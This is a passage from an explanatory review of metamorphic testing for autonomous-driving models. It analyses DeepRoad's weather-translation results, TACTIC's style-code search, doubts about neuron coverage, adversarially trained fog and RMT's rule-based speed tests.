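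The number of inconsistencies is also a poor measure of the number of separate faults. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a single failure lasting five seconds can add 100 to the count. Rwightman's 334 inconsistencies in snow could come from one failure lasting 17 seconds or from hundreds of brief ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the inconsistencies were distributed over the recordings.

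Some later studies have used more informative measures. *AutoMT* (2025) reports the proportion of altered test cases that violate a metamorphic relation, and separately checks whether each case shows the intended visual change.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can also rank models by robustness. Autumn and Chauffeur had placed above Rwightman in Udacity's challenge, yet Rwightman was the most consistent of the three. In snow, Chauffeur was inconsistent on 14 times as many frames as Rwightman at the 10° bound. In rain, the two had almost the same number of inconsistencies at 10°, but Chauffeur had about twice as many at 20°.

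Whether snow or rain is harder also depends on the model. Autumn and Chauffeur have more inconsistencies in snow than in rain at every bound. Rwightman has about twice as many in rain as in snow at 10°, but slightly more in snow at the other three bounds. A tester who reported only one bound could therefore misjudge which weather is harder for Rwightman.

### Why did Autumn fail so badly?

In the rain test, Autumn's count is 5,279 frames at all four bounds, so every prediction that changed by more than 10° also changed by more than 40°. If the test covered both recordings, Autumn's predictions for the other 15,547 frames changed by 10° or less.

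A model that was merely sensitive to rain would be expected to show many moderate changes and fewer large ones, as Chauffeur does. Autumn's pattern looks more like one large failure that is either present or absent. Its output may have stuck near an extreme value, for example, or a software fault may have affected part of the test. The snow results look similar. Subtracting neighbouring columns of the table gives the number of changes of each size:

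| Change in snow | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| 10° to 20° | 33 | 2,734 |
| 20° to 30° | 214 | 1,012 |
| 30° to 40° | 1,149 | 440 |
| Over 40° | 10,239 | 653 |

Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this pattern. They suggest that Autumn did worst because it is purely convolutional and, unlike a recurrent network, does not use earlier frames. This explanation is weak. Autumn uses optical flow, which compares frames over time, so it does use some history. Rwightman's design is unknown, so its good results can't be credited to memory, and only Chauffeur supports the explanation. A lack of memory would also more naturally produce jittery predictions than thousands of changes over 40° with none of moderate size.

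Flicker between frames is another possible cause, because UNIT translated each frame separately and Autumn's steering network takes only the estimated movement as input. Chauffeur's input would flicker too, but Chauffeur extracts features from the images themselves.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect evidence for this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They ran Autumn, Chauffeur and a third model, Komanda, on images from a driving simulator. For 92 of 100 simulated sunny drives, they found a stretch of Udacity's test recording with similar steering angles. They compared each model's average error on the simulated and real images.

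The two errors differed by an average of 0.027 for Autumn, 0.080 for Chauffeur and 0.023 for Komanda, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference stayed below 0.1 in 95.6% of the matched pairs for Autumn, but in only 66.3% for Chauffeur. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found much the same for Autumn and Chauffeur. The suggested explanation is that Chauffeur is overfitted to the texture of real images, while preprocessing protects Autumn.

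Autumn did better than Chauffeur on the simulator's unfamiliar images and far worse on DeepRoad's. A simulator draws every frame from the same three-dimensional scene, so its textures should move consistently as the car drives. That would explain the different results if Autumn can handle strange textures but not flickering ones. Ul Haq and colleagues do not discuss DeepRoad's results in this way, and the evidence is far from conclusive because the matched simulator drives contained no snow or rain. Blur could also explain the difference, since optical flow needs visible detail to track and Zhang and colleagues note that their rainy images are not very sharp.

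Colour is probably not the cause. When Ul Haq and colleagues converted the Udacity test images to monochrome, the models' predictions changed by no more than 0.006° on average. If snow affects these models, it probably does so by changing brightness or texture, or by hiding lane markings.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a simple control that could have separated the effect of translation from that of the weather. UNIT can encode a sunny frame and redraw it as sunny, which adds the network's artefacts without adding snow. If Autumn's predictions also jumped on these redrawn frames, the snow could not be the cause.

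### How much steering is 10 degrees?

It is hard to judge how serious these inconsistencies are because it is unclear what the angles measure. Tian and colleagues took Udacity's values to be the angle of the front wheels, with 1 standing for 25°. If that is right, two predictions within the scale can differ by at most 50°, and a difference of more than 40° means turning the wheels from nearly full lock on one side to nearly full lock on the other. Autumn's predictions would have changed this much on about half of the snowy frames.

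Ul Haq and colleagues adopted the same interpretation but could not find the unit documented anywhere else. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) instead describes the values as steering-wheel angles in radians, so 1 means about 57°. Heyse and Bouton also refer to the steering wheel. In a typical car, the steering wheel turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels. If the values are steering-wheel angles, a 10° inconsistency would move the front wheels by less than 1°.

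Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they converted the models' outputs to degrees, so their smallest bound could mean anything from a slight correction to a sharp swerve.

The 10° bound is still larger than the models' usual errors in sunshine. On Udacity's test recording, Ul Haq and colleagues measured an average error of 0.034 for Autumn and 0.055 for Chauffeur. On the same scale, 10° is 0.40 if 1 means 25°, or 0.17 if the values are radians. Even the smaller figure is three times Chauffeur's average error, so most of the inconsistencies are too large to be ordinary inaccuracy.

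### Using the model's own prediction as the reference

DeepRoad never compares a prediction with the correct angle. It checks only whether the model still gives roughly the answer it gave in sunshine, which can be misleading in two ways. Suppose that the road is straight, the driver steered at 0°, and the error bound is 10°:

| Sunny prediction | Snowy prediction | Difference | DeepRoad's result |
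|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 18° | 3° | Consistent |
| 15° | 1° | 14° | Inconsistent |

In the first case, the model is badly wrong in both kinds of weather but passes. In the second, its prediction is almost correct in snow, but the test counts the improvement as a failure. Comparing the predictions with the driver's steering angle, using the same 10° tolerance, would reverse both results.

How often this happens depends on how accurate the model is in sunshine. Let θ be the correct angle and e = |M(i) − θ| the error on the sunny image. If the translated image has kept its label, θ is correct for that image too. For an inconsistent pair, the two predictions are more than ε apart, so

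|M(τ(i)) − θ| > ε − e.

If the sunny prediction is off by 2° and the bound ε is 10°, an inconsistent snow prediction must be off by more than 8°. A snow prediction that is more accurate than the sunny one can fail the test only if the sunny error was greater than ε/2, or 5° in this example, because two predictions that are each off by at most 5° can't differ by more than 10°.

Autumn's average error on sunny images is about 0.9° or 1.9°, depending on the unit, and Chauffeur's is about 1.4° or 3.2°. For most frames, an inconsistency therefore probably means that the model is wrong on the translated image, if the image's label still holds. The exceptions will tend to be frames where the model's error was already large on the sunny original. Chauffeur is likely to have more of these, since its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, is 0.092, compared with 0.049 for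 Autumn.

A pass is weaker evidence, because the error on the translated image can still be as large as ε + e, the bound plus the error on the original image. At the 40° bound, a model that steers perfectly in sunshine could be 40° wrong in snow without being counted as inconsistent.

Using the model's own prediction still has the advantage of requiring no labels, so a tester can use any sunny video that suits the model. It can also be fairer at junctions. Heyse and Bouton left out turns onto other roads because predicting them requires knowing where the driver intends to go. A steering model that goes straight on while the driver turns right has not necessarily made a mistake, and DeepRoad would not count this as an error if the model also went straight on in the snow.

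But Udacity's frames do have labels, so Zhang and colleagues could have reported both comparisons. The most useful figure would arguably have been the number of frames on which the weather worsened the prediction by more than the error bound. That would have measured the weather's effect without counting predictions that improved.

### Acknowledged limits and attempts at replication

Zhang and colleagues discuss several limits in the conference version of the paper, including the lack of a good standard for judging whether the images were realistic. They printed examples and let readers decide, which they admit is not very objective. They considered the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, but cite research showing that it gives no useful guidance for comparing generative models.

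DeepRoad also acknowledges that the GAN may have dropped trees or cars from some images, but does not estimate how often. Removing a tree would rarely change the correct steering angle, but removing a car could if the driver had been steering around it. In that case, the model might be right to change its prediction.

The DeepRoad paper describes the Udacity dataset as relatively small and the three models as quite simple, and predicts that a more complex model trained on enough data would have far fewer inconsistencies. The results are therefore a poor guide to how commercial systems would have performed, even in 2018. The tests also covered only steering, although careful drivers often respond to snow mainly by slowing down.

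Zhang and colleagues used the original UNIT code to guard against faults in their own software. They could still have made a mistake in passing the translated images to Autumn, which is one possible explanation for its rain count.

DeepRoad's results would be difficult to replicate exactly. Ul Haq and colleagues followed Udacity's published settings but measured a root-mean-square error of 0.092 for Chauffeur, where Udacity had reported 0.058. They attribute the gap to differences in software versions, which Udacity had not recorded precisely. They did not repeat the weather translation, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts DeepRoad's counts. The TACTIC paper reran DeepRoad as a baseline for its method.

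## How does TACTIC search for the weather that causes most errors?

TACTIC searches many kinds of snow for the one that disturbs a steering model most, whereas DeepRoad makes only one snowy version of each source image. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced TACTIC, which uses MUNIT to translate images. MUNIT's style code sets the weather and light of the translated image. TACTIC starts from a random code and alters it repeatedly, keeping the alterations that disturb the model more.

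On one steering model, the night codes that TACTIC found changed the predicted angle by more than 10° in 83% of the images, compared with 13% for random night codes. This may not show how the model would perform when driving at night, because the search rewards any large change in the angle, whether difficult weather or a poor translation caused it.

### The search step by step

Li and colleagues first trained a separate MUNIT network for each condition, using Udacity frames and YouTube videos. They cite five videos, including the rain video and the Greenville snow video that DeepRoad had used. TACTIC then searches the style codes with a (1+1) evolution strategy, which compares one current candidate with one altered copy:

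1. Draw a random style code s.
2. Alter s to get a second code, s′.
3. Translate every source image with each code and run the steering model on the results.
4. Score both codes and keep the better one as the new s.
5. Repeat from step 2 until 100 steps in a row bring no improvement.

Li and colleagues call the surviving code a critical environmental condition. TACTIC then repeats the search from another random code until it has four. The researchers stopped at four because further codes added little to the coverage measures described below.

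TACTIC applies the same style code, a short list of numbers, to every source image. An attack that alters each image separately can exploit the peculiarities of that image, but this code has to work for thousands of frames. Sharing one code is also realistic, since a car usually drives through the same rain for some time. But a style code is hard to interpret. One code may mix light, clouds and the amount of rain, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a tester can look at the resulting images but can't translate the code into a requirement such as "heavy rain at dusk".

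### How TACTIC scores a style code

The score, or fitness, has two parts:

F(s) = F_c(s) + norm(F_d(s)), with norm(x) = x / (x + 1).

F_d is the mean change in the predicted angle. If τ_s is the translation with code s, it is the average of |M(i) − M(τ_s(i))| over all source images i. F_c is meant to reward variety, so that the search does not keep finding the same error. It is the number of neuron regions that the code covers for the first time, divided by the number still uncovered. (The formula allows different weights for the two parts, but Li and colleagues set both to 1.)

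A neuron is a unit of the network that outputs a number for each image. To define the regions, the tester runs the model on its training images and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. The two coverage measures that TACTIC supports come from an earlier set called DeepGauge.

k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the test images reach:

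KMNC = (sections reached, over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons).

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts outputs outside the recorded range instead. Each neuron has one region above its highest training output and one below its lowest:

NBC = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons).

Li and colleagues set k to 1,000. For a small example, take k = 5 and a model with two neurons, A and B, whose outputs on the training images ran from 0 to 10. Some style code gives these results on three images:

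| Image | Output of A | Output of B | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2° |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 4° |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 12° |

Each section is 2 wide. Neuron A's outputs fall in its first and second sections and B's fall in its third and fifth, so KMNC is 4/10, or 40%. Only A's output of 12 lies outside the training range, so NBC is 1/4, or 25%.

Suppose TACTIC uses NBC and has not yet covered any region. Then F_c is 0.25. The mean change in angle is 6°, which norm converts to 6/7 ≈ 0.86, so the fitness is about 1.11. A second code that changes the angle by 12° on average but reaches no new region scores 12/13 ≈ 0.92. TACTIC would keep the first code, although the second changes the angle twice as much.

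The example uses degrees, but the formula doesn't specify a unit, and the choice changes the relative weight of the two parts. In degrees, a rise in the mean change from 10° to 20° adds only 0.04 to the fitness, so a modest gain in coverage can outweigh it. In radians, the same rise adds 0.11.

### What the search found

Li and colleagues tested three public steering models, Chauffeur, Dave-orig and Dave-dropout, in five conditions: night, sunshine, rain, snow by day and snow at night. They translated each of the 5,614 frames in Udacity's test recording, which covers less than five minutes of driving, with four style codes per condition. This gave 22,456 images for each condition. The counts are averages over ten runs.

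The main results are for Dave-orig, a version of a steering network from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with NBC as the coverage measure. Li and colleagues report that the other models and KMNC gave consistent results. They compared TACTIC with two simpler methods. One draws four codes at random. The other, random search, scores codes as TACTIC does but draws each new code at random instead of altering the current one. The table gives each count as a percentage of the 22,456 images:

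| Condition | Random codes, over 10° | Random search, over 10° | TACTIC, over 10° | Random codes, over 40° | Random search, over 40° | TACTIC, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 13.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 19.2% |
| Sunshine | 5.8% | 6.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Rain | 6.6% | 16.2% | 43.6% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Snow by day | 16.1% | 43.3% | 59.9% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
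| Snow at night | 32.6% | 86.1% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 53.8% |

TACTIC found more inconsistencies than either alternative in every condition, and its advantage was greatest for large changes in steering angle. At night, its codes changed the steering angle by more than 40° on an average of 4,303.7 images, compared with 1.9 for random codes. Random search came fairly close to TACTIC at the 10° threshold in both night conditions, but it found few changes above 40° except in snow at night.

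TACTIC picked those four codes because they cause many errors, so the 83% is not the rate at which Dave-orig fails at night in general. The 13% for random codes is a better guide to an ordinary translated night, though what counts as ordinary depends on the night footage that MUNIT learned from.

TACTIC also counts errors on the same 5,614 frames it used to choose the codes. It adjusts so few numbers that it is very unlikely to have fitted individual frames. But the frames come from one short drive, and a code that is critical there may cause few errors on another road. Li and colleagues could have checked this by applying the chosen codes to a second Udacity recording.

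For the comparison, DeepRoad was trained on the same videos, and TACTIC's results were averaged per code. At the 10° bound, TACTIC's codes caused inconsistencies in 87% of night images and 54% of rainy ones, compared with 11% and 9% for DeepRoad. DeepRoad's figures are close to those for random MUNIT codes (13% and 7%), which suggests the gain comes from the search and not from the newer network. The exception is snow at night, where DeepRoad reached 57% and random codes 33%.

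This comparison probably rests on a single run. TACTIC's counts all end in .0, .3, .5 or .8, as rounded averages over four codes would. The 54% for rain is also well above the ten-run average of 44%, so individual runs seem to differ considerably. Li and colleagues do not comment on either point.

Each code took about 15 hours to find. Every step requires 5,614 new translations and predictions, so the last 100 steps, which bring no improvement, use more than 560,000 images. Finding four codes for each of five conditions would take about 300 hours per model. DeepRoad needs only 5,614 translations per condition once its network is trained. Li and colleagues consider TACTIC's search time worthwhile because testing on real roads would take far longer.

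### Sunshine as a rough control

The sunshine condition can also serve as a check on the image translation, though Li and colleagues do not discuss this use. Udacity's images already show mild daytime weather, so giving them another sunny appearance should hardly affect how a car steers. If the predictions change anyway, the translation itself may be responsible.

At the 10° bound, random sunny codes caused 1,300.5 inconsistencies and random rainy codes caused 1,484.5. Rain therefore caused only 184 more than a change from one sunny appearance to another, a difference equal to 12% of the rainy total. At 20°, the sunny codes caused more inconsistencies than the rainy ones (103.8 against 44.9). DeepRoad's images show the same pattern (355 sunny and 487 rainy inconsistencies at 10°, then 40 and 20 at 20°), so it is not specific to MUNIT.

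The same subtraction leaves more for the other conditions:

| Condition | Inconsistencies with random codes, over 10° | Excess over sunshine | Excess as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1,484.5 | 184.0 | 12% |
| Night | 2,971.2 | 1,670.7 | 56% |
| Snow by day | 3,605.2 | 2,304.7 | 64% |
| Snow at night | 7,323.4 | 6,022.9 | 82% |

These shares are rough estimates. The sunny footage came from another camera on other roads, so the sunny codes may also have changed the glare, shadows and road colour, which a steering model should handle too. If so, some of the 1,300.5 errors are real weaknesses. But night and snow require larger changes than sunshine and may add more artefacts, in which case the subtraction removes too little. A better control would be to redraw each frame in its own weather, which DeepRoad also didn't do.

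With searched codes, TACTIC roughly doubled the sunny count, to 2,629.8, but raised the rainy count more than sixfold, to 9,795.2. Translation artefacts like those in ordinary sunny images can't explain that difference. Either some kinds of rain really are difficult for Dave-orig, or the search can spoil an image in more ways with the rain network.

### Did the search find bad weather or bad images?

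A code can raise F_d even if it produces weather that a competent driver couldn't handle. If a night code makes the image so dark that the road disappears, the model's prediction will probably change and raise the fitness. The same happens if the translation bends the road or hides a lane marking, even though the correct steering angle might also have changed. Neither part of the fitness function penalises implausible images.

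NBC may even favour such images. Its score rises when an image produces neuron outputs that the training images never did, and an unfamiliar image is more likely to do so. Both a realistic night scene and a road covered in coloured blotches are unfamiliar to a model trained in daylight.

During training, MUNIT draws the eight numbers in each style code from a standard normal distribution, which gives codes a usual range that could have served as a limit. If TACTIC kept this setting, the length of a random code (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) would average about 2.7, with 99% of codes shorter than 4.5 and only about one in 57,000 longer than 6. MUNIT's training would have included almost no codes that long, so they may not produce a believable image. The fitness function doesn't keep codes within the usual range, and the paper's main text doesn't describe any other part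 of the search that does.

The results for random search give some reason to suspect that TACTIC left it. Li and colleagues changed only the search algorithm for that comparison, so random search presumably also continued until 100 draws in a row brought no gain. Over ten runs with four codes each, it must then have tried more than 4,000 rainy codes. The ones it kept caused no changes over 40°, while TACTIC's caused an average of 687.7. Codes like TACTIC's must therefore be rare among ordinary ones, or lie outside the range altogether. The evidence can't separate these explanations, because a good search would also find rare codes inside the range. Publishing the lengths of the final codes would go a long way towards settling the matter. (Li and colleagues do not make this argument.)

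TACTIC's own plausibility check came after the search, in a questionnaire that included 20 of its images. It would have been safer to limit the search itself, for instance by rejecting any code longer than 4.5.

### Does neuron coverage help to find errors?

The coverage part of the fitness function builds on neuron coverage, which *DeepTest* had also used. In ordinary software, programmers measure how many lines of code their tests run, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. A neural network runs the same lines for every image, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. It distinguishes between test sets far better than line coverage does. Even 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks.

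But higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They used two standard attacks that make tiny changes to an image until a model errs, and added a term that pushes the model's neurons towards more even activation. This produced 2,095 test sets with varying coverage. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, for different combinations of model, attack and threshold. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

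Two of the eight models were versions of the NVIDIA steering network tested on Udacity images, so the study is especially relevant to Dave-orig. For these two, no correlation between coverage and attack success exceeded 0.30. As the weight on the added coverage term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. In 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and measures of naturalness, higher coverage went with less natural images.

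Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective when generating tests, though they don't claim it is useless. Coverage is half of TACTIC's fitness function. But their results don't directly apply to TACTIC, because they changed pixels instead of the weather and measured basic neuron coverage, not KMNC or NBC.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether test sets with higher KMNC or NBC coverage reveal more faults in image classifiers. It grouped misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. The correlation between coverage and faults was positive and statistically significant in 5 of 30 combinations of model and test-set size for KMNC, and in 2 of 30 for NBC. A measure of how varied the images are did better, with correlations mostly between 0.25 and 0.4.

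Retraining experiments don't support the use of coverage either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers retrained on test images that had increased coverage with classifiers retrained on images that had not, and found no significant difference in model quality. Methods guided by coverage also found fewer errors than attacks that use the model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output.

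One reply was NLC, proposed in 2023 and intended as a better measure. It drops sections and thresholds and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, alone and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests can lower NLC. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 bring it down to 62.5. KMNC and NBC avoid this problem because a region stays covered once an image has reached it.

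Kim and colleagues also question judging coverage by its correlation with faults. A test set of only extreme cases can find many faults but cover little of a network's behaviour, while a broad set of ordinary cases can cover much of it and find few faults. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that coverage measures nothing. This defence doesn't help TACTIC much, because Li and colleagues use coverage to represent the diversity of errors. Their F_c counts regions that any translated image reaches, including images on which the model steers correctly. A code can have a high F_c because neuron outputs vary, even if it causes very few errors or the errors are all alike.

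In TACTIC's results, coverage and the number of inconsistencies are only loosely connected. The sunny codes reached an NBC of 13.8%, almost twice the 7.3% for rain, but caused only about a quarter as many inconsistencies. In daytime snow, DeepRoad's images had slightly higher coverage than TACTIC's (3.8% against 3.3%) but caused a third as many inconsistencies.

The ablation study does not show whether F_c contributes anything, because it changes only the search algorithm, not the fitness function. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools probably succeeded because they searched directly for errors, not because they reached high coverage. The same may be true of TACTIC, since F_d directly rewards changes in the angle. Setting the weight of F_c to zero would have tested this, but Li and colleagues left the study of the weights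 to future work.

### Training the generator to mislead the model

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* went further than TACTIC, a year earlier. Instead of searching among the styles of a finished network, it trains the generator itself to make fog that changes the steering angle. It adds a term to CycleGAN's loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_CycleGAN + α · (δ − |M(G(x)) − M(x)|).

Here x is a sunny image, G(x) is its foggy version, and δ is the smallest change in steering angle that the researchers wanted, which they set to 0.5 radians (about 29°). The weight α was 0.2. The term gets smaller as the two predictions move apart, so training favours fog that misleads the model. Training requires the steering model's gradients, whereas TACTIC needs only the model's predictions and neuron outputs.

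The generator learned from about 3,700 sunny images and 3,700 photographs of real fog around Zurich, at 128×128 pixels. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* compared its fog with that of a CycleGAN trained without the extra term. Predictions for the two kinds of fog differed by an average of 1.09 radians (62°) for a steering model called AutoPilot and 0.76 radians (44°) for one from Comma AI. With another translation network, DistanceGAN, the differences were 1.31 and 0.58 radians. This comparison isolates the effect of training the generator to mislead the steering models better than a comparison with the sunny original would, because both images come from the same kind of network and are meant to show fog.

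Image quality was hard to preserve. The paper describes the images at α = 0.5 as "completely wrecked". Adding a similar term for the reverse conversion, from fog to sunshine, also distorted the images, and the paper warns that a generator could even produce blank images, since these can also change the steering angle. Ten people judged the images made at the chosen α of 0.2. On average, nearly 48% found the fog real enough when compared with the Zurich photographs, and 43% preferred it to ordinary CycleGAN fog.

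The formula may be part of the problem. δ is a constant, so it shifts the loss without affecting how training adjusts the generator. The loss keeps rewarding larger changes after the angle has moved by 0.5 radians, which fits the much larger average changes the paper reports. Yet the paper found that δ = 0 ruined the images and δ = 1 slowed training. The formula as printed can't produce those differences, so they may come from chance or from a code detail the paper doesn't mention.

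TACTIC's approach is arguably safer for testing. It doesn't change the generator after training it on real footage, and it adjusts one style code for the whole drive. A generator trained against a steering model can tailor the fog to each image, and could learn a faint pattern that fools the model but looks like ordinary fog to a driver. The compression check suggested earlier for CycleGAN's hidden patterns would be worth running here too.

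Training the models on versions of their images with the misleading fog reduced their errors on foggy test images. AutoPilot's average deviation fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians, and Comma AI's from 1.88 to 0.20. As with DeepTest's filters, the same method made the training and test images, so the gain may not carry over to real fog.

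## Should other driving outputs, such as speed and detected objects, stay the same in bad weather?

Not all driving outputs should stay the same in bad weather. The steering tests described so far count any large change in the output as a mistake, because the road bends the same way in rain as in sunshine. But a careful driver slows down in rain, so a model that predicts the same speed in both conditions may be faulty. Detected objects are a mixed case, because the cars on a road are still there at dusk but may no longer be visible in the camera's images.

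### Speed needs a relation with a direction

A speed model takes a camera image and outputs a driving speed. Let x₁ be its prediction for the source image and x₂ its prediction for the translated one. The steering tests required |x₁ − x₂| to be small. For speed at night, a tester could require x₂ < x₁, or ask for a minimum slowdown, such as

(x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 10%.

Suppose the model predicts 80 km/h by day. A night prediction of 79 km/h satisfies the plain rule but not the 10% rule, and 81 km/h breaks both. A prediction of 5 km/h satisfies both, although driving that slowly on an open road at night is dangerous. A sensible relation would therefore also limit how far the speed may fall.

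Requiring a change also catches a model that always gives the same answer, which the steering tests could not.

However, the rule doesn't hold for every image. A car moving at 10 km/h in a traffic jam doesn't need to go slower after dark. A tester could require only that the car not speed up (x₂ ≤ x₁), which would cause fewer false alarms, but then the model that always gives the same answer would pass again.

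### How RMT turns a traffic rule into a test

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, present a tool called RMT that accepts such rules in plain English. One of their rules comes from German driving advice: if the time changes to night, the car should slow down. RMT processes it as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into an "if" part and a "then" part.
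2. It compares the nouns in the "if" part with a list of things found in traffic scenes, including road markings, vehicles, weather and time of day. The comparison allows for similar words, so "person" matches "pedestrian".
3. It matches the verb to one of three image changes: add, remove or replace. Here, night replaces day.
4. It converts the "then" part into a formula. "Slow down" becomes x₁ > x₂, and "keep the same" becomes |x₁ − x₂| ≤ δ, where δ is a tolerance.
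5. It makes the new images, runs the model on both versions and counts the violations, meaning the pairs whose outputs break the relation.

The same grammar covers "should not increase" and "less than 50%", so a tester could also write the more cautious speed rules. *AutoMT* later used a large language model to parse traffic rules into statements of the form "given this road, when this changes, then the car should do that".

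RMT adds pedestrians and signs by pasting them in from other photographs. To remove lane lines or replace buildings, it uses Pix2pixHD, a GAN that draws a street scene from a map labelling every pixel. It uses image translation only to change the weather or time of day, with a UNIT network trained on BDD100K.

### RMT's results, with night separated from the rest

Deng and colleagues tested three networks, each trained to predict steering and speed. Epoch came from the Udacity challenge, while VGG16 and ResNet101 are image classifiers that they adapted for driving. From 942 source images in the A2D2 driving dataset, they report 3,846 new images and these violations:

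| Change and expected response | Image pairs | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian appears: slow down | 532 | 294 | 46 | 68 |
| Pedestrian appears: slow down by at least 30% | 532 | 521 | 509 | 510 |
| Pedestrian appears, then comes closer: slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 239 | 115 | 74 |
| Speed-limit sign appears: slow down | 425 | 244 | 39 | 63 |
| Lane lines disappear: same steering | 476 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
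| Buildings become trees: same steering | 604 | 9 | 256 | 0 |
| Day becomes night: slow down | 942 | 877 | 273 | 226 |
| Total | 3,846 | 2,184 | 1,314 | 941 |

Only the night rule involves image translation. It accounts for 40% of Epoch's violations, 21% of VGG16's and 24% of ResNet101's, so the totals are a poor measure of how weather or darkness affects the models. The 30% rule adds over 500 violations to every model's total, and the researchers chose its threshold themselves rather than taking it from a traffic law.

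At night, Epoch broke the rule on 93% of the images. If darkness had merely scattered its predictions in both directions, about half would have fallen and passed. Epoch must therefore have predicted the same speed or a higher one almost every time. The other two models passed on most images, but stricter versions of the rule separate them clearly. The table gives the share of images on which each model slowed down by the required amount, calculated from the violation rates that Deng and colleagues report:

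| Required slowdown at night | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 7% | 71% | 76% |
| At least 10% | 1% | 31% | 73% |
| At least 30% | 1% | 8% | 38% |
| At least 50% | under 1% | 4% | 21% |

More than half of VGG16's passes are slowdowns of less than 10%, which may be little more than ordinary inaccuracy. ResNet101 cut its speed by at least half on about a fifth of the images, which could be excessive but still passes under the rule.

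Deng and colleagues also ran the familiar test in which rain must not change the steering angle. They made the rain with a simple filter like DeepTest's, with UNIT as in DeepRoad, and with a newer translation network called UGATIT:

| Source of the rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.2% | 53.2% | 0% |
| UNIT | 1.2% | 57.4% | 0.1% |
| UGATIT | 2.1% | 58.0% | 0.2% |

They conclude that more advanced image generation reveals more faults. For VGG16, though, UGATIT revealed only five more violations than UNIT among 942 images, and the number of violations depended far more on the driving model than on which GAN generated the rain.

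In a further test on 532 images, rain added by UNIT caused violations on 67% of images for Epoch, 15% for VGG16 and 53% for ResNet101. The paper doesn't state which relation was violated, but it was presumably that the car should slow down, since pedestrians were added later in the test. If so, VGG16 was the best of the three at adjusting its speed in rain, although it was the worst at steering.

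This reversal can happen because a network that hardly reacts to the image will do well when the output must stay the same and badly when it must change. Deng and colleagues suspect something like this of Epoch, whose predictions they call conservative, perhaps because its design is so simple. A tester who runs both kinds of test has a better chance of telling such insensitivity from skill.

### Did people agree that the violations were errors?

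Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people online to judge VGG16's predictions on 345 image pairs, aiming for eight raters per pair. The raters scored each prediction from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable) without knowing whether RMT had flagged it.

If the rules identify real errors, raters should give the flagged predictions low scores. For most rules, the median score of these predictions was 6. The exceptions were the change from buildings to trees, which averaged about 4, and the night rule, which averaged about 5. Across all the rules, flagged predictions scored higher on average than unflagged ones. Deng and colleagues still conclude that the raters saw the violations as likely errors, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

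The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Flagged cases made up only about 5% of the pedestrian images that the raters saw, but 35% of the night images, so the night result is among the better supported. There, the raters did tend to score flagged predictions lower than unflagged ones, but still on the reasonable side of the scale. One likely reason is that the rule had no tolerance. It flags a prediction that rises from 50 to 50.5 km/h at night, and few drivers would object to that. (This explanation is an inference, not one that Deng and colleagues offer.)

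### Rain at night, and fog by degrees

Real bad weather often combines several difficulties. In *SMET*, Ao and Pan (2021) tested three steering models on 1,000 image pairs with an error bound of 5°. Changing day to night caused violations on 13.5% to 17.3% of the pairs. Adding rain as well as night raised this to between 45.5% and 47.1%. They see this as evidence that complex scenes expose faults better.

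That may be right, but combining two image changes also gives the software two chances to damage the picture. Ao and Pan report no control for this, such as translating each image to night and back to day.

One of Ao and Pan's three models was Autumn, which had done so badly in DeepRoad but had the fewest violations of the three at night in their tests. They trained their own copy and used a different condition, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they add to the doubt about whether Autumn's design explains its failure in DeepRoad.

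Their speed tests did not involve weather. When they added a pedestrian to the road, three speed models failed to slow down in 74% to 78% of cases.

Pan and colleagues (2021) instead varied the amount of a single condition, fog. According to Song and colleagues, the method adds fog of different densities and directions to clear images, checks each result for realism, and requires the steering angle to stay the same. The fog comes from either OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, or foggy-CycleGAN, a version of CycleGAN that takes the desired amount of fog as an input.

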